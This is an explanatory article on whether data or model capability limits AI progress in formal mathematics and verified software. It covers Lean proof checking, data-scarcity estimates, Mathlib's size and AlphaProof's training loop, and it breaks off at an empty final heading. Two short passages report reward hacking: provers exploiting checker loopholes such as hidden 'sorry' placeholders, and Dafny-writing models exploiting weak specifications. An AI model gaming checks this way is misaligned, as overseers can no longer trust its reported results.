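# Data or Models: What Limits AI Progress in Mathematics and Other Formal Domains

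## What the question asks, and what a formal domain is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns depends on data, which are the examples it learns from, and on a model, which here means the system that does the learning and the computing power behind it. People wrote most of the text that today's language models learn from, but in a few fields models can also generate their own training data. In these fields a computer can decide whether an answer is correct, so a model can attempt problems, a program can discard the wrong attempts, and the model can train on the rest. The leading example is mathematics written in a machine-readable language, and another is proofs that software meets its specification.

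Researchers disagree about whether data or models hold back AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites some who expect a lack of high-quality data to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and others who find that better algorithms mostly get more out of existing data, so data need not become a bottleneck. In fields with automatic checking, the answer depends a good deal on what "holding back" means and where one draws the line between data and model.

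### A theorem, its proof and its checker

A formal domain is a field in which a computer program, called the checker, can decide mechanically whether a proposed answer is correct. Arithmetic is a formal domain, unlike literary criticism.

Most of the experiments on this subject use Lean, a proof assistant, which is a programming language for writing mathematical statements together with their proofs. Here is a complete Lean proof that if a whole number n is even, then so is every multiple m × n:

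```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_multiple (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. The statement runs from the word `theorem` to the sign `:=`. It introduces two natural numbers, m and n, and a hypothesis h that n is even, with the conclusion after the colon. The four lines below are the proof. "Even" in Mathlib means "equal to some number plus itself", so the first step uses the hypothesis to get a number k with n = k + k. The second step supplies m × k as the number whose double is m × n. The third replaces n by k + k, which leaves the equation m(k + k) = mk + mk, and the last step proves this equation by ordinary algebra.

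Instructions like these four are called tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes them as small programs that build a "proof term", a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, then verifies that the term is a valid construction, so the tactics themselves don't have to be trusted. If the second line had been `use k`, the remaining equation would have been m(k + k) = k + k, which is false for most m, so the algebra step would have failed and Lean would have reported an error.

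The kernel's check can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of programs that translate ordinary mathematics into formal language, contains an example. The source text factored n² + 5n + 4 incorrectly, which led to the claim that 1/(n² + 5n + 4) equals 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)). The correct factors are (n + 1)(n + 4), so the claim is false for ordinary fractions. But the translating program had declared n a natural number, and Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. Both sides therefore equal 0, which makes the formal statement a true but trivial theorem.

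Errors of this kind can be hard to spot. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false. The third replaces "there is an x such that for every y" with "for every y there is an x", which anyone can prove by choosing x equal to y. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. In the paper's pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

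The kernel also does not rank theorems by how interesting they are. It accepts a proof that 330 − 10 = 330 − 10 just as it accepts a proof of a deep result. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, consider it almost impossible at present to score originality by an automatic rule, because novelty and cleverness are too vague to turn into a deterministic signal.

Software verification has the same strengths and the same gap. According to the Lean project's textbook, there is no sharp distinction between verifying a piece of mathematics and verifying that a system is correct, since both require first describing the object in mathematical terms. That description can leave things out. For example, the seL4 operating-system core has machine-checked security proofs, but the project notes that its proof of confidentiality excludes timing channels, which let an outsider infer a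 secret from how long an operation takes.

Formal domains are attractive for training because checking an answer is far easier than finding one. If 30 tactics look plausible at each step of a 20-step proof, there are 30²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.5 × 10²⁹, but checking any one of them means running only 20 steps. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has exact versions of this contrast. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the arrangement to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it. Because the checker is small and independent, a proof that passes deserves confidence no matter how complicated and unreliable the search for it was.

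### Learning from the checker's verdict

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage of training, the model predicts tokens in an enormous body of text, and after each guess a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. A shorter second stage trains the model on selected examples of the task. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, Hubert and colleagues used about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text in the first stage and about 300,000 examples from human-written Mathlib proofs in the second. Each example pairs the state of a proof with the tactic that a person applied next.

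Both stages teach imitation. Reinforcement learning, the stage after them, needs no model answer. The system tries something, receives a score called the reward, and shifts toward whatever scored well. For formal proofs Chen and Jiang describe the simplest possible reward: 1 if the prover accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. Write p_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ produces the proof y when given the statement x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise, and the direction in which to move the parameters, are

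$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Since R is either 0 or 1, J is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The second expression averages over attempts, and each accepted proof shifts the parameters to make that proof more probable. A rejected attempt contributes nothing. Common refinements also make failed attempts less probable, but a statement still provides little or no guidance if every attempt at it fails.

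Chen and Jiang call this the problem of sparse reward, and it arises early. If a model proves a theorem once in a thousand tries on average and gets 64 tries, it has about a 94% chance of never succeeding. To reduce the problem, AlphaProof searches through proofs step by step, applies a small penalty for each tactic so that shorter proofs score better, and tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so that it can also learn from false ones.

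The reward is only as reliable as the checker, because a proof that exploits a loophole earns the same reward of 1 as a valid proof, and training then makes the model exploit the loophole more often. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and an ordinary check of one theorem can miss a `sorry` in another theorem that the first depends on. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. It recommends comparing them against a trusted copy of the statement, restricting the axioms they may use, and checking them with several independently written kernels.

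### What makes a constraint binding

Development economists faced a similar problem when they advised poor countries on which reforms to attempt first. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed ranking constraints by the benefit from relaxing each one, rather than starting with the largest distortion in the economy. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, for instance, yet gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax, because its firms see few investments worth borrowing for.

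Carried over to AI, the binding constraint is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would raise progress most. To compare unlike inputs such as proofs and processors one needs a common measure, and the usual choice is the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output that follows from a one-percent change in one input, other inputs fixed. For progress P and an input X,

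$$\varepsilon_{P,X}=\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial \log X}.$$

The binding constraint is then the input with the largest elasticity.

An invented example shows that the way inputs combine matters a great deal. Let D = 20 be an index of data and M = 80 an index of model capability, so that data is the scarcer input by four to one.

| | Inputs substitute: P = D + M | Scarcer input sets the pace: P = min(D, M) | As before, but a little data goes a long way: P = min(5D, M) |
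|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 10% more data (D = 22) | 102 | 22 | 80 |
| 10% more model capability (M = 88) | 108 | 20 | 88 |

Where the inputs substitute for each other, the model is the binding constraint even though data is scarce, because the elasticity of progress is 0.8 for the model and 0.2 for data. Even if data never grew again, better models could carry progress from 100 to 200 and beyond. The choice of measure matters, since one more unit of either input would add one point of progress. Where the scarcer input sets the pace, data is the binding constraint and a better model adds nothing. The last column uses the same rule, except that one unit of data supports five units of progress. Data is as scarce as before, but more of it is useless until M passes 100, when data becomes the binding constraint.

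So data can be scarce without being the constraint. Whether it is the constraint also depends on how far the inputs can replace each other and how much of each the work requires.

Estimates of the first exist for ordinary language models. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76 for the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training text. A value of 0 means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in the "min" columns, and values of 1 or more mean they substitute readily. Model size and text are therefore complements, though looser ones than the "min" rule implies.

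*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates the elasticity of substitution between data and model size at 0.98 in a simple two-class classification task. The formula used restricts the value to between 0 and 1, so it could not have shown strong substitution even if it existed. Both results also assume that data is a stock supplied from outside, an assumption that a checker undermines.

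Hao and Merrill also derive a way to tell whether data or computing costs limit a company. In their model, when hardware becomes more efficient, a profit-seeking company limited by a fixed supply of data spends less on training because it has nothing further to buy with the savings, while a company limited by computing costs trains larger models on more data.

### Where the model ends and the data begins

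The model side includes size, the learning algorithm and computing power, which can change separately. Cunningham and colleagues measure an algorithm's efficiency by the computing needed to reach a given capability level. By one such measure, algorithmic progress had reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, 700-fold by 2026.

Data can also run short in different ways. Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three, and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of *quantity* calls for more examples like the existing ones, such as another hundred thousand Lean proofs at the same level. A shortage of *quality* calls for examples that teach the same skills better, such as harder problems or expert step-by-step solutions. A shortage of *coverage* means that the data lack some knowledge or skill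 altogether. AlphaProof had this problem with geometry, and more algebra proofs would not have fixed it. Hubert and colleagues left geometry out of their collection of Olympiad problems because Mathlib did not support Olympiad-style geometry.

The two inputs are harder to separate than this accounting suggests. An algorithm that learns twice as much from each example has much the same effect as twice the data. Forethought also considers it quite plausible that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better data.

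A deeper complication arises once the model makes the data. Suppose a laboratory has a computing budget K, each attempt at a proof costs c, and the model's solve rate is p. The number of accepted proofs it can expect is

$$N=\frac{K}{c}\,p.$$

Ten million attempts at a solve rate of 0.1% yield 10,000 accepted proofs. A better model with a solve rate of 2% yields 200,000 from the same number of attempts, and the weaker model could match that with twenty times as many attempts. Training on those proofs should in turn raise the solve rate, so the model and its data supply depend on each other. This calculation counts only the number of proofs. Many of the 200,000 may be repeated proofs of easy statements, and more attempts yield no proofs of statements for which the solve rate is zero.

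A laboratory can thus use computing power to obtain either input, by training a larger network or by generating and checking more attempts. AlphaProof's main reinforcement-learning phase used the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's specialised chips running for 20 days, and the system learned from experience it generated itself. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) finds that computing power can only partly substitute for data in AI generally, because synthetic data cannot fully replace diverse real-world data for unusual cases and new domains.

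The definition of a binding constraint requires holding the other inputs fixed, which takes care when the model generates the data. If a laboratory replaces its model with a stronger one and uses it to generate a new set of proofs, both inputs have changed, and the resulting gain can't be attributed to either alone. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to train different models on the same set of proofs, or keep the model and computing budget fixed and vary the proofs.

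## How scarce human-made data is, and what the scarcity has cost

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a prominent paper from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that language models would exhaust this stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

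The whole internet holds far more text than that, 3,100 trillion tokens by Villalobos's estimate, according to a 2024 feature by Nicola Jones in Nature. The smaller figure excludes text too poor to train on and counts the rest more than once, because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. Counting the repeats multiplied the estimate by two to five, so without them the stock would be roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

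Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections to estimate when this stock will run out. One extends the past growth of training sets. The other uses the expected growth in computing power to calculate how much text a model would need if its developer divided the computing budget most efficiently between model size and text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, which they expected in 2028. But companies often "overtrain", meaning that they train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If developers overtrained fivefold, the text would run out in 2027, and at a hundredfold it would have run out in 2025. Llama 3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, was overtrained about tenfold.

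An earlier version of the estimate, from 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The projected date moved later because researchers learned to use existing text better. They found that carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated supply fivefold, and that repeating text during training does little harm.

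*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web data, against a fourfold yearly increase in the computing power used for training. Site owners are also closing more of their text to crawlers. Jones reports that the restricted share of tokens in the best and most-used web collections rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Private text such as messages might add another 1,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos thinks that would delay the shortage by only a year and a half.

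Running out of new human-made data would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that by enlarging models while keeping the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could gain as much as from a hundredfold increase in computing power before reaching a plateau. They excluded synthetic data from their count, arguing that it had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

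### What a second reading is worth

Each pass through a training set is an epoch. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, after which the benefit fades. They described this with an "effective" amount of data,

$$\hat D = U\left[1+R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right],$$

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs after the first, and R* a constant fitted to experiments. For small R the formula gives about U(1 + R), as if every repeat were fresh. For large R it levels off at U(1 + R*), however long training continues.

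Repeating data too many times can make a model worse, but this formula only allows for repeats becoming useless. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and found that past some point the models overfit, meaning they fit the peculiarities of the training text and get worse at predicting new text. Larger models overfit sooner. The simplest version of their correction adds a penalty to the predicted error, proportional to R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters.

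They then tested the advice that follows from each formula. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, Muennighoff's formula recommended a model of 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

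*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures how much a repeated token helps a model compared with a fresh one. For a model with 59 million parameters, each repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh token. At that rate, reading one billion tokens four times would train the model as well as reading 3.43 billion different tokens once, because the three billion repeated tokens would count as 2.43 billion fresh ones. For a model with one billion parameters reading the same text, the value was 0.59, which makes four readings worth about 2.8 billion fresh tokens.

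In Chai and Xiong's main experiments, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh data. The average value of a repeat fell to half that of fresh data after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports a compatible result from theory and language-model experiments. Epoch AI's multiplier of two to five therefore looks reasonable, although Chai and Xiong's largest model had only two billion parameters.

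With the training method fixed, a limited corpus also limits the useful size of the model. According to Chai and Xiong's fitted curves, the best result for 500 million unique tokens is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they studied, using more computing power than that makes the model worse.

Kim and colleagues showed that a different training method moves this limit a long way. They assumed a fixed supply of 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. Under the standard method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual value, and error fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of separately trained models helped further, and three models of 300 million parameters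 together beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined improvements.

That last number compares fitted curves extrapolated to infinite computing power, on a very small corpus. Kim and colleagues made a more direct comparison in mathematics. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical web text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion. For ordinary text, then, computing power and better algorithms can make up for a lot of missing data.

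### How small the formal libraries are

The supply of human-made formal mathematics is smaller by several orders of magnitude. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) reports that Mathlib held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in September 2026. The Lean project says Mathlib has nearly two million lines, which is about 50 million tokens at a generous 25 tokens a line. That is about one token for every 1,500 in the mathematical web text that Kim and colleagues used, and one for every six million in Epoch's stock.

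Mathlib grows faster than the web. In May 2024, Testa (2024) posted an automatic count of 160,386 theorems, and *Lean Finder* (2025) gives more than 230,000 for October 2025. Together with the latest figure, these counts imply growth of about 28% a year, far below the growth of computing power. The community that built Mathlib is small, with 588 contributors listed on the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page.

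Lean's library is also only one of several. In the 2025 discussion *Size of lean/mathlib*, Huch listed eight proof assistants whose libraries exceed a million lines, including Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar. Each has its own language, so developers can't simply add proofs from the others to a model's Lean examples.

Fifty million tokens is the size of the smallest corpus in the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, and a large model trained on Mathlib alone would overfit quickly. In practice, a prover trains on Mathlib after training on a lot of ordinary text and code, as AlphaProof did. Formulas fitted to training from scratch do not directly apply to that second stage.

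Verified software appears to be even scarcer. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, calls the body of verified code "orders of magnitude smaller" than mathematical proof libraries, but gives no count. The claim is plausible given the labour involved, since Tan cites published projects with three to ten lines of proof for every line of code.

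Tan's own experiment shows that quality is scarce as well. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver checks each program against a written specification. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting specifications too weak to define the intended behaviour. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the models revise their programs using the verifier's messages, the share that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

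### Where Mathlib has gaps

Mathlib's coverage is uneven. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields. They could not yet state 23 of them in Lean because Mathlib lacked the necessary material. They had trouble with Riemannian geometry (the study of curved spaces), where the library lacked the Bishop–Gromov inequality, a standard result about how fast volume grows.

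Some gaps are less obvious than a missing subject. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes between results that are absent, results that exist in an unusable form, and results that need only a short combination of existing parts. The version of Mathlib it audited had no central limit theorem, the basic result that suitably scaled sums of many independent quantities approach a bell curve. The library had one by October 2026. *MathlibLemma* (2026) draws attention to small facts that mathematicians use without comment. When one is missing, a prover has to derive it in the middle of another proof.

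Models perform very unevenly across fields. On MathAdv, the best specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 22% of the problems, but every system tested scored zero on topology, including an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training data and library coverage may both contribute, but their comparison can't establish either cause because the topology problems may be harder.

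On the same test, GPT-5.4 without the agent tools correctly answered 64% of the ordinary-language questions that asked for a value, but produced Lean proofs for only 11% of the problems. Finding a value is easier than proving a theorem, so the gap overstates the difficulty added by the formal language. But Yuan and colleagues also found many failed proofs that had a sensible mathematical idea and went wrong in Lean, for example by citing a lemma that does not exist.

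*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a better-controlled test of how much provers depend on Mathlib. The mathematician Terence Tao has written a Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* that builds many standard concepts from scratch. Taylor and colleagues restated 150 of its exercises with Mathlib's definitions, keeping the mathematics the same. Every prompt included the definitions needed to state the exercise. The specialised provers, in the first five rows below, had 128 attempts at each exercise, and the general models had 8.

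| Model | Solved with Tao's definitions | Solved with Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 38% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 41% | 69% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 37% | 71% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 22% | 50% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 49% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47% | 70% |

The specialised provers' solve rates were about 26 percentage points lower on average with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's. The gap grew with the number of new definitions an exercise needed. On exercises that needed none, the average solve rates were almost equal, at 67% and 68%. On exercises that needed ten or more, the average was 6% with Tao's definitions and 53% with Mathlib's.

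Part of this loss comes from the extra proofs the model has to write. One exercise asks for a proof by backwards induction on the natural numbers. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definition of the natural numbers and in none with Tao's, where it first had to prove elementary facts about addition and order that Mathlib already supplies. The experiment therefore measures the combined benefit of having a library and having trained on it. It also tests new definitions of familiar objects, which is a milder problem than working in a field with no training data.

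A larger model recovered some of the loss from missing coverage. The Goedel prover with 32 billion parameters scored 12 points higher than the one with 8 billion when using Tao's definitions, but only 2 points higher with Mathlib's.

### Evidence that more human proofs would help

Papers on theorem proving often open by naming scarce data as the main obstacle. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemy*, write that "the key challenge of theorem-proving lies in data scarcity", citing two earlier papers. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists mathematical text among the kinds of data in acutely short supply. It is easy to verify that formal proofs are scarce, but few experiments test whether this scarcity is what limits progress.

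Wu and colleagues did vary the amount of formal data, but the data they added were synthetic. Their program took each Mathlib theorem and used other theorems in the library to replace one of its assumptions or its conclusion. For instance, a theorem that assumes two numbers a and b are coprime yields a variant that instead assumes some multiple of a leaves remainder 1 when divided by b, which implies the original assumption. The variant's proof derives the original assumption and then repeats the original proof.

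In this way they turned 110,657 theorems into 6,326,649. Training on the variants raised the solve rate by 4.70 percentage points on held-out Mathlib theorems whose proofs used at least one fact absent from the training data, and by 2.47 points on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean. These gains are modest for 57 times as many theorems. But the variants closely resemble their originals, so the result mainly shows the effect of quantity, and not how much the same number of human-written theorems, with new ideas and subjects, would have helped.

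Nabi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that Lean training data matter. They compared two general models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to versions of the same models that other researchers had trained further on Lean proofs. This training raised the share of miniF2F problems solved within 32 attempts by 33 to 38 percentage points. The specialised 8-billion-parameter model also beat the general 32-billion-parameter model by 29 to 35 points, so on this test Lean training helped more than a fourfold increase in size. Adding relevant Mathlib entries to the prompt never raised the share by more than 3 points, so access to the library was a poor substitute for training on Lean proofs.

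The specialised models, however, learned largely through expert iteration, in which a model generates proofs and trains on the ones that pass the checker. Their advantage shows that checked proofs and the training that used them are valuable, but we can infer little from it about how many of those proofs people had to write.

The claim that a shortage of human-written proofs is the main obstacle to theorem proving has not been tested directly. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on a tenth, a third and all of Mathlib's human-written proofs, with equal computing budgets. To test coverage, researchers would withhold every proof from one field, replace them with an equal number from other fields, and measure performance on the withheld field. Neither Wu and colleagues' experiment nor Nabi and colleagues' comparison does this, and Yuan and Taylor tested models that others had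 already trained.

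## Turning human problems into checked training data

Human-written Lean proofs are scarce, but there are many mathematics problems written in ordinary language. A prover can learn from these problems without seeing anyone's solutions, as long as it has formal statements to attempt and a checker to judge its attempts. Autoformalization produces the statements by translating ordinary mathematical text into Lean. Expert iteration then produces the proofs by repeatedly attempting the statements, checking the attempts and retraining the prover on those that pass.

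Polu, Han and Sutskever at OpenAI built an early version of this loop, which they called "statement curriculum learning". Hubert and colleagues report in their comparison that it solved 36.6% of the miniF2F test problems. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and Shao (2024) added large-scale machine translation of high-school and undergraduate competition problems into Lean. They filtered out poor statements, generated proofs and trained on them. Their model proved 5 of 148 formalized problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), while GPT-4 proved none.

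### One problem through the loop

Kripner and Straka (2026) give a school-level example in *NanoProof*, their paper on an open prover modelled on AlphaProof. The problem is to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for every complex number x, where i is the square root of −1.

A translating model first writes the problem as a Lean statement with the proof left blank. It must state any assumptions the original may leave unsaid, in this case that x is a complex number. Lean then confirms that the statement is well formed.

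Next, the prover proposes several tactics for the goal, Lean runs them, and the prover continues from the resulting positions. NanoProof found a 30-tactic proof of this equation that Lean accepted, even though most of the tactics moved terms back and forth needlessly.

A pruning program then removed one tactic at a time and rechecked what was left. Three tactics survived. Lightly tidied and with comments added, the result is:

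```lean
import Mathlib
open Complex

theorem sum_of_squares (x : ℂ) :
    x ^ 2 + 49 = (x + 7 * I) * (x - 7 * I) := by
  rw [← sub_eq_zero]   -- replace a = b by a - b = 0
  ring_nf              -- multiply out and collect terms
  norm_num             -- use I ^ 2 = -1 to finish
```

Subtracting the right side from the left leaves 49 + 49i², which is zero because i² = −1.

In the last stage, retraining, NanoProof stores only the short proof and turns each step into an example that pairs a goal with the tactic that worked on it. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to move everything to one side and multiply out on similar equations. The program also renames variables and reorders hypotheses at random, so one proof yields many slightly different examples. In one representative run, pruning shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. The loop can therefore improve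 both the quality and the quantity of its data without human editing.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof uses the same loop on a far larger scale. In pre-training, its 3-billion-parameter network went through 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics roughly 50 times, whereas in ordinary training repeated text loses much of its value after four or five passes. Hubert and colleagues discouraged memorisation by hiding stretches of text for the network to reconstruct and by switching off random parts of the network.

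Fine-tuning on human Lean proofs was tiny by comparison. The 300,000 examples from Mathlib contain about 5 million tokens of tactics, and training on them took about 10 chip-days (a chip-day is one of Google's specialised AI chips running for a day). This stage taught the network Lean's syntax and how to estimate the number of steps a proof still needs.

The translator required much more work. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model generated similar reasoning for other problems, which produced about 7,000 examples for training a specialised version of Gemini. This translator then learned by expert iteration too, using problems that already had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof, running with little compute, tried to prove that each translation was equivalent to the correct one. The translations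 it proved equivalent were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

AlphaProof's translation system turned about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some were alternative translations of the same problem, and others came from rerunning the problems through improved translators. For questions such as "find all n", the system inserted a plausible answer, because a Lean proof needs a definite claim. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then used to learn from the statements.

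To prove a statement, AlphaProof builds a tree of possible proofs. At each new position the network proposes six tactics, and the system discards those that Lean rejects. The search then repeatedly walks down the tree, choosing at each position s the tactic a with the highest value of

$$\gamma^{\,d(s,a)-1}+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

Here d is the estimated number of steps left in the proof, π is the probability that the network gives the tactic, and N is the number of times the search has tried a tactic. γ is 0.99, so the left-hand term is 1 for a tactic that should finish the proof at once and about 0.61 for one that should need 50 steps. The other term favours tactics the search has rarely tried. Its weight c grows slowly with the number of visits, and τ reduces the influence of the network's probabilities.

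The reward is −1 for each tactic. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, only the one with the longest proof counts. If a tactic leaves two subgoals that take 3 and 5 more tactics, the total is −6, not −9. This encourages the system to split problems into subgoals of similar difficulty.

A scheduling program chooses which statements the system attempts, and assigns a proof half the time and a disproof the other half. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, it gives full weight to new statements and to those the system solves only sometimes. Statements still unsolved after eight attempts get a tenth of that weight, and statements proved twelve times in a row get a thousandth. The program drops a statement once the system disproves it. Computing power therefore goes mainly to problems at the edge of the system's ability, where it can learn from a success.

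The network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, by imitating their tactics. Hubert and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, but it is also expert iteration, with a tree search generating the proof attempts. Throughout training, 10% of each batch comes from human proofs in Mathlib. If these were drawn evenly, the network would train on each of the 300,000 human examples nearly 1,400 times over a million updates of 4,096 examples each.

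### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested the system on that year's IMO. The company had stopped AlphaProof's main training before the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem.

Several of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in ten-minute searches. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

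AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6, two in algebra and one in number theory. Only five contestants solved problem 6. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that each proof took two to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. With the geometry problem, the combined system scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

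It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Translation had also been less accurate for combinatorics. On 50 representative IMO problems, the translator's single attempt was right for 81% of the algebra problems and 77% of the number theory problems, but only 33% of the combinatorics problems. The training set may therefore have contained fewer faithful combinatorics statements, which would be a data problem. But combinatorics results may also be harder to prove in Lean, and the published results can't separate the two explanations.

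AlphaProof's results are no longer the state of the art. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) combined Anthropic's general-purpose Fable 5 model with a search program, without training the model further. The system proved all six formalized problems from the 2026 IMO and 669 of the 672 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench. A strong enough general model can evidently reach this level without a specialised training loop, although Anthropic may have included checked proofs in Fable 5's training data.

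### Training on variants of a single problem

AlphaProof made new training data while working on its hardest problems, including the three it solved at the IMO. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini receives the Lean statement of the target problem and a selection from 791 examples of how to vary a problem, then writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Another program systematically changes individual hypotheses and conclusions. The system generates more variants from the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, and produces hundreds of thousands for one target.

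A copy of AlphaProof then runs the usual training loop on these variants and the target. The easier variants give it proofs to learn from while every attempt at the target still fails, which addresses the problem of sparse reward. Training stops once the system proves the target.

Hubert and colleagues measured the gain on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry and on 189 held-out PutnamBench problems:

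| Method | Average computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added about 15 percentage points on the IMO problems and 17 on PutnamBench, but used a thousand times as much computing as the longer search. The 258 IMO problems took 500 chip-days each, or about 129,000 in total, which is more than AlphaProof's entire main training used.

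It is unclear how much of this gain came from the new data. Between 2 chip-minutes and 12 chip-hours, search gained about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, search alone would have reached about 56% on the IMO problems and 53% on PutnamBench with 500 chip-days. The rate may well have fallen, since searches tend to get stuck, but the table includes no search with a comparable budget to test this. It does show that more computing power could still improve results on a fixed set of problems without new human proofs.

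### A reproduction on a small budget

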